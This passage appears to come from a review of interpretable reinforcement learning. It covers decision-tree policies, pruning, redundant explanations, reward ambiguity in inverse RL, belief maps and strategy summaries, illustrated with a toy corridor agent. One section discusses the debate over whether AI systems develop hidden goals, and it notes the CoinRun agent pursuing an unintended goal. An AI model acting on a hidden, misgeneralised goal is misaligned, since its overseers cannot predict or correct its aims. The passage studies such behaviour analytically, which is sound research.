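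Kohler and colleagues tested this on a grid of four cells, where the best tree uses a single test to move right in the left column and down otherwise. Q-learning found this tree in only 3% of runs. When the agent could see the state and still had the testing actions, Q-learning found the best policy in 50% of runs, so the extra actions weren't the main obstacle. In a sorting task where the agent's choices had no effect on what came next, the algorithms consistently found the right tree despite the partial observability.

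Imitation can fail on the same grid. Once the agent is at the goal, all moves are equally good, and a network-like teacher may happen to choose "left" there. The teacher then uses three actions, which a tree with one test can't copy because it has only two leaves. VIPER often missed the best tree for this reason, but it nearly always found it when the teacher broke ties at random. On CartPole, the imitated trees were reliably good and almost identical between runs, so the instability that Ding and colleagues found doesn't always occur. Kohler and colleagues recommend that researchers concentrate on imitation, or on trees whose structure is fixed before training.

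### Optimising the tree with policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO improve a network by making many small changes to its numbers. They don't work directly on a tree, because a small change to a threshold either has no effect on an observation or sends it down a different branch. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by fitting a new tree at every step. Their method, DTPO, starts with a single leaf that gives all actions the same probability, and then repeats these steps:

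1. The tree plays for 10,000 time steps. A separate network estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than expected.
2. For every observation, the algorithm calculates how the action probabilities should shift to favour actions with a high advantage. If "right" did well, for example, its target might rise from 0.5 to 0.6.
3. A standard tree-fitting program builds a new tree that predicts these targets, and the algorithm keeps the new tree if it improves the objective.

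Every tenth round, the algorithm also tests a copy of the tree in which each leaf always takes its most probable action. After 1,500 rounds, it returns the best of these copies. The finished policy does not use the network that estimates advantages.

DTPO doesn't hide the state from the tree, so it avoids CUSTARD's partially observable problem. It isn't guaranteed to find the best tree, and Vos and Verwer warn that it can get stuck on a mediocre one. They didn't compare it with CUSTARD because they believed that CUSTARD requires a complete model of the environment. Kohler and colleagues deny that it does.

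They compared it with VIPER, limiting both methods to 16 leaves. The table shows average returns over three training runs for six of the 17 environments.

| Environment | VIPER tree | DTPO tree | Deep Q-network | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 367 | 494 | 306 | 493 |
| CartPole, starting with the pole hanging down | 444 | 414 | 599 | 517 |
| Pendulum | −207 | −628 | −154 | −149 |
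| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Three-dimensional navigation | 0 | 49.3 | 0 | 53.2 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

VIPER's trees do well and fail on the same tasks as the deep Q-network they imitate, and the navigation task is one where both fail. DTPO tends to succeed where PPO does, though not on the pendulum. Neither method is better overall, and with only three runs some of the gaps are unreliable. VIPER's CartPole average, for instance, has a standard error of 121.

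### How much return a small tree gives up

The number of leaves a tree needs varies greatly between tasks. Vos and Verwer got close to the best return with 4 leaves on CartPole and 16 on the pendulum, but needed 64 to 128 when the pole started hanging down. These figures come from the best of six runs.

Ringer and Tokic instead grew large trees and then pruned them. Even before pruning, their trees scored only 5,023 on the running robot and 1,815 on the walking robot, compared with 8,898 and 3,917 for the networks. But on a spacecraft-landing task, the tree outscored its teacher, 233 to 149.

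One of their pruning steps merges neighbouring leaves that give the same action, which leaves the policy unchanged. Their other methods change the policy by limiting the tree's depth, removing splits where nearly all the training examples have the same action, or removing the nodes that the agent visits least often. The last method worked best in most environments. It also measures the return after each cut and undoes the cut if the return drops too far, because some rarely visited nodes turned out to be crucial.

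In most environments, the return held up as the tree shrank, then fell sharply below a certain size. The landing task with continuous controls followed this pattern less clearly. Its average return was 236.5 with 1,024 leaves, 137.9 with 116 and 206.4 with 32. This dip and recovery may be partly noise, because the returns within each average varied by roughly 90 to 165 points either way.

A pruned tree is still exactly traceable, but the measured return reflects only the situations that came up in the test episodes. For example, agent B never reaches its two "left" leaves in the training corridor, so pruning them doesn't lower the return there, but it turns agent B into agent A.

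A tree is a simple program made of nested if-statements, and policies can also be written as other kinds of program. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) produced about 40,000 small policies by imitation, including trees that test one input at a time, trees that test weighted sums of inputs, linear formulas and tiny neural networks. They wrote each policy as plain Python code without loops, then measured its size in bytes and the time it took to choose an action. Size is meant to indicate how hard the whole policy is to read, and time is meant to indicate how hard it is to work out a single action.

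No type of program was best on every task. A tiny network offered the best trade-off between simplicity and return on a landing task, and a tree did on Pong. The ranking also depended on the measure, because a tree can take a long time to read in full but little time to follow for one action. Simplicity doesn't always reduce return, since policies had to be fairly simple to win on Pong. On the submarine game Seaquest, whose observations contain 180 numbers, none of the small policies reached the target score, though a larger tree might have. The study measured bytes and seconds, which are only rough substitutes for testing the policies with readers.

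One of its examples, a linear program for MountainCar, shows why short code may not be enough. The program calculates three weighted sums of position and velocity and takes the action with the largest sum. At position −0.5 and velocity 0.03, the sums are −0.83 for "push left", 0.15 for "idle" and 0.68 for "push right", so the car pushes right. A reader can check this with a calculator, but the reason for the action is that one sum exceeds the other two, and that is hard to put into words.

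### Reading a path as a reason

When each test in a tree uses only one input, the natural reason for an action is the list of conditions on the path to its leaf. Vos and Verwer read their CartPole tree this way. If the pole is leaning and turning in the same direction, the cart moves in that direction. If the pole leans one way and turns the other, the cart moves towards the side where the pole leans.

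These rules can be summarised as always moving the cart towards the side where the pole leans, whichever way the pole is turning, but this summary isn't exact. The tree tests the direction of turning, and Vos and Verwer describe the two branches below that test as almost equal, so the direction changes the action for some observations. A reader can't tell from the tree whether the pole would stay up if the cart followed the summary for those observations too.

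A path can also contain conditions that don't affect the action. When agent B is in cell 3 and the coin is in cell 4, the path in its tree is "the agent is in cell 2 or 3, and the coin is in cell 3 or 4, so move right". But the tree also gives "right" for a coin in cell 3 or 4 when the agent is in cell 0 or 1. The agent's cell is on the path only because the tree happens to test it first. The same is true of the path for a coin in cell 0 and an agent in cell 0 or 1, so two of the tree's four paths contain a redundant condition.

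*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) studies unnecessary conditions in the paths of decision trees in general. It defines a proper explanation as a set of conditions that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are, but no longer does so if any condition is removed. One example is a textbook tree that predicts whether someone will read a message. One of its paths predicts that the person will read a message that is short, belongs to an existing thread and comes from a known author. The thread condition is unnecessary, because the tree also predicts that the person will read any short message that starts a new thread.

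A path can provably be longer than the proper explanation by an arbitrarily large factor, even in the smallest tree for a given function, so choosing a better tree does not always solve the problem. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) reports the redundancy in trees from two learning programs. In one tree for predicting reoffending, with 611 nodes and 306 paths, 53% of the paths were redundant.

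Redundant conditions are easy to remove. One can drop each condition in turn and check whether any path with a different output has become possible. If none has, one can leave the condition out. Izza and colleagues show that this takes polynomial time, and in practice a negligible amount. The result depends on the order in which one tries the conditions, since an output can have several proper explanations. Shortening also doesn't add ideas that the tree lacks. For agent B with the coin in cell 4, the shortened reason is "the coin is in cell 3 or 4". This is correct, but no path in the tree contains the simpler idea that the coin is to the agent's right.

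### Unnamed features and pixels

A tree can express that idea if it has an input for it, such as the distance c − x. Ding and colleagues noticed that a hand-written controller for landing a spacecraft works this way, first calculating two intermediate quantities, how much to turn and how much to hover, and then basing its decision on them. An ordinary tree for this controller repeats the same tests on several branches, so Ding and colleagues use cascading trees, which have one part that calculates a few new features and another that uses them to make the decision.

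This makes the tree smaller, but the new features are unnamed weighted sums learned in training. A reader would recognise c − x as the distance to the coin, but would have to work out what a weighted sum of eight inputs measures before understanding a test on it. Topin and colleagues likewise state that people can understand the parts of a tree separately only if they can interpret its inputs.

A tree that takes pixels as input could be traced exactly, but its paths would consist of conditions on the brightness of individual pixels. Vos and Verwer left out image-based environments for this reason. Bastani and colleagues' Pong tree uses seven numbers, such as the ball's position and velocity, although the network it imitates takes the screen as input. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues used versions of the Atari games that supply the objects on the screen as a list of numbers.

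These numbers may be easy to get in a simulator, but a robot with a camera needs another program to find the objects, and that program is often a neural network. The tree then lets us trace a move exactly to the list of objects, but not to the image. Suppose agent B had a camera, and its object detector mistook a yellow sign on the left for the coin. The agent would walk left, and we could correctly trace the move through the tree to the coin's listed position, but the tree wouldn't show that the detector was wrong.

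## What the mapping leaves undetermined

None of these obstacles arises in the corridor, where the inputs have plain names, the agents read them correctly, and each agent's exact rule fits on one line. Even there, an exact copy of the policy narrows down an agent's goal, what it expected to happen and how training produced its policy, but usually doesn't determine any of them.

### Rewards that fit the same policy

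One way to state an agent's goal is to name a reward function for which its policy is optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher return from any state. Three simple candidates for the corridor are a reward of 1 for reaching the coin, a reward of 1 for reaching the exit, and a cost of 1 for every move. When the coin is to the agent's right, as it always is in training, moving right is a best move under all three. The best moves differ only on the six observations with the coin to the left:

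| Agent's cell | Coin's cell | Reward for the coin | Reward for the exit | Cost per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | left | right | left |
| 2 | 0 | left | right | either |
| 2 | 1 | left | right | left |
| 3 | 0 | left | right | right |
| 3 | 1 | left | right | right |
| 3 | 2 | left | right | either |

Agent A always acts as the exit reward requires, and agent B as the coin reward requires. The exact mapping therefore rules out goals that a record of training would leave open. For example, if agent A acts optimally, its goal can't be the coin alone.

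A goal can also combine these rewards. Suppose the exit is worth 1 and the coin is worth k. Agent A's policy is optimal for any k up to 0.81. This limit comes from the case where the agent is in cell 1 and the coin is in cell 0, so that one step left earns k immediately and three steps right earn 1, discounted to 0.81. Agent B's policy is likewise optimal if the coin is worth 1 and either the exit is worth up to 0.81 or each move has a penalty of up to about 0.47.

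The statement that agent A ignores the coin can therefore mean that the coin's position never affects its action or that the coin has no value in its goal. The mapping proves only the first, because a reward of 0.8 for the coin and 1 for the exit leads to exactly the same moves.

### How far the reward can vary

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal and treats the size of this set as a key difficulty. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, for which every policy is optimal. The paper suggests choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from worse ones. This is a sensible convention, but the policy doesn't show that the chosen reward is the right one.

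Some changes to a reward never affect which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a family of them known as potential-based shaping:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the action a leads from state s to state s′, and the potential Φ can be any function of the state that is zero once the episode is over. Along a path, the amount added on entering a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it. The return of every path from the same starting state therefore changes by the same amount, so the best path stays the best.

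For example, let Φ be 1 while the agent is in cell 3 and 0 otherwise, and put the coin in cell 4. Entering cell 3 now adds 0.9 to the reward and leaving it subtracts 1, so the final step to the coin earns 1 − 1 = 0. An agent that starts in cell 2 and walks right gets its whole reward for entering cell 3 and nothing for the coin, but its return is still 0.9. In cell 3, the Q-value of "right" falls from 1 to 0 and that of "left" from 0.81 to −0.19, so "right" is still better by 0.19. Both rewards have the same optimal policy, although we might describe one as a desire for the coin and the other as a desire to be in cell 3.

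Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, shaping is the only change that keeps the same actions optimal in every environment. Many more changes do this in a single known environment. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show how to construct all of them in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. One first picks any number for each state as the best return from there under the new reward. One then sets the reward for each optimal action so that taking it, and acting optimally afterwards, yields exactly that return, and sets the reward for every other action low enough to yield less.

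They also work out how much other information about an agent would reveal about its reward. Some agents choose better actions more often according to a fixed formula. If we know the formula, their action probabilities show how much better one action is than another. These probabilities determine the reward up to shaping and a second change, which moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without altering the action's average reward. Q-values determine the reward up to the second change alone. In the corridor each move has only one outcome, so correct Q-values would determine the reward for every move.

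However, a trained network's Q-values may be incorrect. In cell 3, the Q-network imagined earlier for agent A has fixed outputs of 1 for "right" and 0.81 for "left". These values are incorrect for the coin reward when the coin is in cell 1, but they are exactly correct for a reward of 1 at the exit, because an agent that steps left and then turns round reaches the exit on its third move. We could therefore describe agent A as having either incorrect Q-values for the coin reward or correct ones for the exit reward.

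Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, generalise this problem. They split an agent into a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into a policy. Without assumptions about the planner, any reward is compatible with any policy, since the planner could produce that policy regardless of the reward. Agent B might have the goal of getting coins and a planner that pursues it well, or the goal of avoiding coins and a planner that always picks the worst action for that goal. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the two explanations are about equally simple.

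Some rewards that fit a policy merely restate it. For agents that choose actions probabilistically, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that the logarithm of the policy's action probabilities is a reward that reproduces the policy. This reward doesn't explain the policy, because it values each action by how likely the agent already is to take it.

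Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about human preferences. Engineers know more about a trained agent, since they chose its learning algorithm and training reward. This knowledge makes the stranger planners implausible, but it doesn't fully settle the agent's goal. For example, the CoinRun agent was trained with a reward for coins and ran past them.

### When the ambiguity matters

We don't need to know agent B's reward to predict its moves, because the mapping already gives them. The reward matters if someone retrains the agent in a changed environment. A reward for the coin alone fits the original agent B as well as a reward that also includes 0.8 for the exit. Suppose the floor becomes slippery, so that each step left fails half the time and leaves the agent where it was. For an agent in cell 3, a coin in cell 0 is then worth 0.61 instead of 0.81. An agent retrained with a reward for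 the coin alone should still go left, but one also rewarded for the exit should go right.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward inferred in one environment can be almost completely wrong in another where actions have different outcomes. This worst case depends on letting the reward vary with the state an action leads to. But Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that observing behaviour for the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, can identify the reward. Their result applies to agents that are rewarded for keeping their choices somewhat random. It also requires a separate policy for each setting, so a single mapping isn't enough.

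### What the agent expected

Even if we know the reward, we may not know which events the agent expected to bring it. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, illustrate this with a small decision problem. The agent moves up or down twice, earning 2 if both moves are in the same direction and 1 if they differ. There is no discounting, so both first moves have a Q-value of 2. If we know only that the starting state is worth 2, we can't tell whether the agent expects to go up twice or down twice.

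According to a theorem by Yau and colleagues, it is impossible to recover an agent's expected outcomes after training whenever the decision problem has several optimal policies. They conclude that one has to record the expectations while the agent learns. Their method does this in a second table, the belief map, kept alongside the Q-values. For each state and action, the belief map H(s, a) lists how often the agent should expect to visit every state and take every action from then on, with later visits discounted.

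Both tables are updated after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a*) − Q(s, a)]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, a* is the action with the highest Q-value in s′, and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction. The term 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0s everywhere else. The two rules are the same except that one adds up rewards and the other adds up visits.

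Suppose an agent in the corridor walks twice from cell 2 to a coin in cell 4, with α = 0.5 and both tables starting at zero.

1. On the first walk, moving right from cell 2 earns nothing, so its Q-value stays at 0. Its belief map records 0.5 of a visit to cell 2. Moving right from cell 3 reaches the coin, so its Q-value becomes 0.5 and its belief map records 0.5 of a visit to cell 3.
2. On the second walk, the Q-value of moving right from cell 2 rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Its belief map now shows 0.75 for moving right from cell 2 and 0.225 for moving right from cell 3.
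3. After many walks, the belief map for moving right from cell 2 approaches 1 for that move and 0.9 for moving right from cell 3. The Q-value approaches 0.9.

At each stage, the Q-value equals the sum of every expected visit times its reward. Only the move from cell 3 to the coin has a reward, so the sum after the second walk is 0.225 × 1. Yau and colleagues prove that this equality always holds if both tables start at zero and the reward depends only on the state and action. It holds at the start because both sides are zero, and each update preserves it by changing both tables in the same way.

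A belief map can be wrong even when its expected visits, multiplied by their rewards and summed, equal the Q-value. In the corridor, we could change the expected visits for any move without a reward, and the sum would stay the same. The map is credible because it comes from the same experiences as the Q-values. The agent never uses the map to choose an action, so "belief" is a loose term for what it contains.

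Belief maps also grow quickly. The corridor has 16 observations on which the agent can choose between two actions, so its Q-table has 32 numbers and its belief map has 32 × 32 = 1,024. For larger problems, Yau and colleagues train a second network to estimate the map. The proof no longer applies because networks start with random numbers instead of zeros, and the researchers warn that the map could then attribute the wrong intention to an agent.

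### Ties and simulations

The theorem's example depends on a tie between two first moves, and on knowing only the value of the starting state. With the complete policy, we can look up which way the agent goes first and what it does next. A complete Q-table would leave open only the choice between the tied first moves, since the Q-values after the first move show that the agent will continue in the same direction. The theorem is therefore a much weaker claim about exact mappings than about single values.

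Ties also occur outside invented examples. Yau and colleagues studied a game in which a taxi drives around a grid to collect and deliver a passenger. They compared the belief maps for the agent's best and second-best actions and found two different routes that were equally good.

With a model of the environment as well as the policy, we can simulate what will happen after any action. In the corridor, this fully answers what the actual consequences are, but the agent may have learned to expect something else. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack player normally and another on a small, fixed set of past games. The second player's belief map greatly overstated the risk of going bust after taking a card, so that player stopped taking cards too early. An exact mapping would show when it stops, and a simulation would show how often another card would have lost the game, but neither would reveal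 the exaggerated risk that led it to stop. This example doesn't depend on a tie, so it is better evidence for recording expectations than the theorem is.

A belief map can differ from a simulation even when the agent hasn't made a mistake. Yau and colleagues' cart-pole agent received only rough ranges for the positions and speeds of the cart and pole. The simulation started from one exact state and always ran the same way, while the belief map covered everything that could follow from a range of similar states.

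A policy can itself contain a model of the environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for agents that receive a goal as input and can achieve many different goals. The proof uses goals that offer a choice, such as making a step on a slippery floor succeed either at most three times in ten tries or more often than that. One can estimate how slippery the floor is by varying the threshold of three and observing which option the agent pursues.

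The estimate improves with the length of the goals the agent can handle. If P is the true probability of an outcome, n is the largest number of subgoals in a sequence, and δ is the agent's maximum failure rate relative to a perfect agent, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The error is at most 0.1 for a step that succeeds half the time and a perfect agent that can handle 51 subgoals. But if an agent considers only the immediate result of its next action, nobody can recover anything about the environment from its policy.

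Agents A and B receive no goals as input, so the result doesn't apply to them. The method also recovers how the environment actually works, whereas the blackjack player's mistake was in what it expected. Richens and colleagues can recover an agent's own model only by assuming that it has one and acts almost optimally according to it. They note that planning derives a policy from a goal and a model, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model, and their method derives a model from a policy and a goal. Each method needs two of the three, and an exact mapping from observations to actions supplies only the policy.

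### Different histories with the same result

The argument about training histories is simpler and doesn't depend on ties. Agent A's rule could have come from training with the coin always in cell 4, from training with a reward for the exit, or from a programmer who typed "move right". The mapping is identical in all three cases, so nobody can use it to tell them apart.

A recording of everything an agent did in training might not show whether it received a shaping reward. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) compares two Q-learning agents. One receives an extra shaping reward based on a potential Φ. The other doesn't, but its Q-values start higher by Φ(s) in every state s. Given the same experiences, each update changes both agents' Q-values by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at Φ(s). Since this difference is the same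 for every action in a state, it doesn't affect which action has the highest Q-value.

With the potential used earlier, one agent would get a bonus for entering cell 3, while the other would start with Q-values that are 1 higher there. The two agents would have the same probability of taking each action at every stage of training, as long as they choose actions by comparing Q-values. An observer would need to see the rewards or the starting values to tell them apart. The proof covers Q-learning with a table and extends to some related methods, but not to deep networks.

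In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) looked for the same effect in neural networks. They trained 100 networks to imitate one expert in a taxi game, changing only the random numbers used in training. A formal check showed that 82 of them behaved identically in every situation they could reach while completing five jobs. The networks still differed in how strongly each input influenced their outputs. The differences were modest, and the same input was the most influential in all 21 networks whose rankings the paper lists.

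However, these networks didn't have identical mappings. When Gross and colleagues tested five of the networks on seven jobs rather than the original five, the probability of finishing ranged from 0 to 100% across networks. Like agents A and B, the networks matched on the original task but not everywhere. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that different histories can produce the same policy.

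A network's weights might hold traces of its training that the mapping omits, but this is not guaranteed. Finding out which episode produced a behaviour generally requires records from training, such as the log that Irfan and colleagues replayed for their driving agent.

### Whether there is a goal to find

All this assumes that agent A has a goal that the mapping fails to reveal. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) rejects this assumption. It argues against the idea that AI systems are likely to develop hidden aims and defends a view it calls goal reductionism. On this view, an agent learns habits that different situations trigger, and talk of goals only summarises the resulting behaviour, because there is no further fact about what the agent is after.

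Belrose and Pope support this with an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, which look to it like small black dots. Fodor asked whether the frog aims at flies or at black dots, and noted that natural selection couldn't favour one aim over the other where nearly all the dots are flies. Belrose and Pope reply that the frog needn't have such a precise aim. Similarly, if two rewards lead to the same action on every observation, a reductionist can say they are two descriptions of one policy and that neither is the true goal.

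Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reach a similar conclusion. They ask whether a mouse heading for cheese wants that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and argue that several answers can be equally valid if each predicts the mouse's behaviour well. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier couldn't tell from the weights which task a network had learned. This experiment is less convincing because a network's weights fully determine what it does, so the failure may only show that the classifier was too weak.

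Reductionism has an advantage for policies like agent A's because it avoids the search for a hidden fact that no experiment on the policy could uncover, and it explains why stating a goal can still be useful. Ng and Russell, in a passage quoted in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), note that a reward function is often a much shorter description of behaviour than a policy. A short description can be worth having even if other descriptions also fit.

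The view is less convincing for systems that explicitly search for good plans. Belrose and Pope describe an imaginary hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They point out that the system's overall behaviour may not amount to avoiding lawsuits, because it also depends on which plans the system generates and on the classifier's errors. But the classifier is still part of the system and helps explain its choices. A lookup table could have the same inputs and outputs without containing a classifier, so the mapping alone doesn't determine whether the system has one.

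Reductionism also leaves the other two gaps open. Whatever we think about goals, the blackjack player's training produced exaggerated estimates of the risk, and there is a fact about how agent A was trained.

On this view, some descriptions of a goal are still better than others. In the corridor, the exit is at the right-hand end, so "agent A heads for the exit" and "agent A heads for the right-hand end" fit its moves equally well. But agent A's rule doesn't depend on where the exit is. If someone moved the exit to cell 0, agent A would still walk right, so the second description is better.

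## Describing general strategies

Agent A's one-line rule is easy to turn into a strategy explanation because anyone who reads it can see everything the agent will do. For a large policy, researchers usually start from recordings of the agent's behaviour and reduce them to something a person can understand, such as a few video clips, a set of landmarks, a logical formula or a page of text.

### Clips of important moments

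Watching an agent in full is tedious, since a self-driving car may spend an hour stuck in traffic. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, therefore select short clips around the states where the choice of action matters most. They define the importance of a state as the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

For an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this is the same number that VIPER uses to weight its training examples. With the coin in cell 4, the corridor has these gaps:

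| Agent's cell | Q-value of "right" | Q-value of "left" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.171 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.656 | 0.154 |
| 0 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.073 |

A summary with room for one clip would show the step from cell 3 to the coin.

In Amir and Amir's experiments, the algorithm ran an agent through 50 simulated games and kept a list of the five most important states so far. A new state replaced the least important one on the list if the new state's gap was larger. Each clip covered 40 states, ten of them after the important one, so that viewers saw what led up to the decision and what followed. Because the most important states are often alike, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one instead.

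The agents played Ms. Pac-Man with varying skill, and participants chose one to play on their behalf. They picked the better agent significantly more often after watching HIGHLIGHTS clips than after watching random clips or the opening of a recording. The more varied clips helped further.

The algorithm discards habits that hardly affect the return, even frequent ones, such as a car's preference for one of two equally fast lanes. The gap also depends on actions the agent would never take. If the corridor agent had a third action that ended the episode with no reward, the gap in cell 3 would jump from 0.19 to 1. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) uses a later version that subtracts the second-highest Q-value instead of the lowest, which would leave the gap at 0.19. In either version, viewers see examples and have to work out the strategy themselves.

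### Landmarks on the agent's route

A decision tree groups observations that lead to the same action. In a building with four rooms, the positions from which an agent moves up may be scattered over all four, so a reader learns little from seeing them as a group. Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, group states by where the policy leads:

1. They work out the probability p that the agent moves from one state to another in a single step, and treat −log p as the length of that step. A certain step has length 0 and a step with probability 0.5 has length 0.69, so the shortest path between two states is also the most likely one.
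2. They group the states so that likely paths connect the members of each group. A state that lies on many paths out of a group tends to join that group.
3. Within each group, they pick out strategic states. These lie on many of the paths out of the group and are far from each other.

Suppose the corridor's cells form two groups, the first with cells 0 and 1 and the second with cells 2 to 4. All of agent A's paths from cell 0 to the second group pass through cell 1, and none of its paths from cell 1 pass through cell 0. Cell 1 is therefore the first group's strategic state.

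In the building with four rooms, the groups roughly matched the rooms and the strategic states were the doors. The explanation is then that the policy heads for the open doors and prefers the one that leads to the room with the goal. This is much easier to follow than a list of the action at every position, but it omits which way the agent steps from each one.

Luss and colleagues call strategic states intermediate goals, which is more than their calculation shows. Any agent that changes rooms has to use a door, and agent A passes through cell 1 because the corridor has no other route. A preference for one door over another depends on the policy, so it is better evidence of a strategy. The method has to be given the final goal, which it treats as the only strategic state in the group that contains it. Someone would therefore have to decide in advance whether agent A was after the coin or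 the exit.

For large environments, the method covers only the states within a fixed number of moves from a starting point. With five possible actions, ten moves could lead to nearly 10 million states. But many sequences of moves end in the same state, and in a small version of Pac-Man the number of states grew as if there were only two or three actions. Because each explanation covers only the states near its starting point, a reader may need many of them to understand the whole policy.

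An earlier method, from *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), starts with every state in one group and repeatedly splits it by the most important features. It then draws a graph of how the agent moves between the groups. A reader can see which features define each group but has to follow the graph to find out where the agent is going.

### Formulas for sequences of events

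Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic, so it can directly express rules that clips and landmarks cannot, such as "it never attacks until reinforcements arrive". G means that something holds at every step, F that it holds at some present or future step, X that it holds at the next step, and U that one thing holds until another does.

In *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022) infer such formulas from recordings of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which their agents tried to capture an enemy command centre. They first convert each moment of an episode into a list of yes-or-no features describing the situation and troop movements. An agent may play differently when it meets a barrier or a larger army, so they then cluster the episodes and look for formulas that explain each cluster.

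Sorting requires comparing episodes of different lengths. Sequeira and colleagues use a discounted count for features of the situation. With a discount factor of 0.9, a feature true at steps 0 and 3 scores 1 + 0.729 = 1.729, so early events count for more than late ones. For actions, they measure how closely one action follows another, which distinguishes "retreat, then attack" from "attack, then retreat". They report that the clusters showed distinct strategies and that the formulas captured important aspects of those strategies.

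The table gives three example formulas for the corridor in this format. In the last two columns, the coin is in cell 1 and the agent starts in cell 3.

| Formula | Meaning | Both agents in training | Agent A, coin moved | Agent B, coin moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(moves right) | It always moves right | true | true | false |
| F(at the coin) | It reaches the coin at some point | true | false | true |
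| G(coin to the right ⇒ moves right) | Whenever the coin is to the right, it moves right | true | true | true |

A formula is true or false of a given recording, so anyone can check it against new episodes without arguing about what the words mean. But all three formulas are true of every training episode, so the recordings give no reason to prefer "it always moves right" to "it reaches the coin". A formula can mention only features that someone has defined, so if the list didn't include the coin, the algorithm could find the first formula but not the other two. Converting to yes-or-no features also discards amounts, such as how far the troops retreated, unless a feature covers them.

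### Summaries written by a language model

A large language model can turn recordings into ordinary prose. Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, developed a method for this called SySLLM, which has four steps:

1. The agent plays 50 episodes. A program with hand-written rules turns every observation and action into a caption, for example that a locked door is ahead and a key is to the left, and that the agent moves forward. It stores each pair of captions with the reward and the number of the episode.
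2. The language model receives these captions together with general instructions, a description of the task and its rules, and a request for a concise summary. If there are too many captions for the model's input, it summarises them in batches and then summarises the summaries.
3. The model generates ten candidate summaries, which differ because its choice of words is partly random.
4. A second model converts each candidate into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program averages the ten lists, ranks the candidates by their distance from the average, and selects the fifth closest.

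The fifth candidate is chosen because those near the average tend to be too general and those far from it too detailed. This rule compares the candidates only with each other, not with the agent's behaviour, so if all ten contain the same mistake, the selected summary will too.

Admoni and colleagues used SySLLM on nine agents. Three of them played a game that required finding a key and unlocking a door. The first could see an area of 7 × 7 cells and unlocked the door in 93% of its episodes, the second could see only 3 × 3 cells and unlocked it in 77%, and the third acted at random and never unlocked it. According to SySLLM's summaries, the first agent turned towards the nearest key or door, the second followed the wall on its right and reacted only to nearby objects, and the third often picked up keys and dropped them again. One of two agents trained on a simplified version of Minecraft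 gathered basic resources reliably but struggled with more advanced achievements. The researchers recorded five long episodes for each of these two agents instead of 50.

They checked some of these claims against statistics. The summary for the first agent gives an average of 15 to 25 steps per episode, and the measured average was 20.25. Other checks are weaker. For example, they cite the same agent's success rate as evidence that it turns towards the nearest key or door, but an agent that took a different route could succeed just as often.

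### Agreement with experts

Six graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning also wrote summaries of eight agents, with three students covering each agent. They watched a two-minute video of each agent and followed nearly the same instructions as the language model. The researchers split all the summaries into single claims and compared them, counting 1 for a match and 0.5 for a partial match. The students then judged the claims in SySLLM's summaries that they hadn't made themselves.

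Recall is the share of an expert's claims that SySLLM's summary also contained, and precision is the share of SySLLM's claims that the experts supported. Average recall was 0.840 and average precision was 0.839. Recall varied more between agents, from 0.687 for the best door-unlocking agent to 0.931 for the resource gatherer. The same summary of the door-unlocking agent covered 50% of one expert's claims and 92% of another's, so the experts had noticed different things.

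The precision score gives only a rough idea of how many claims were unsupported, because Admoni and colleagues don't report rejections separately from partial matches. The summaries lost about 16% of the possible credit. If all of this came from rejections, about one claim in six was unsupported. If it all came from partial matches, about one in three was only partly right. Admoni and colleagues call such errors rare and give one example that all three experts rejected, a claim that an agent frequently checked for walls in its path and in neighbouring cells. This claim is about what the agent pays attention to, which neither a video nor a list of captions would show.

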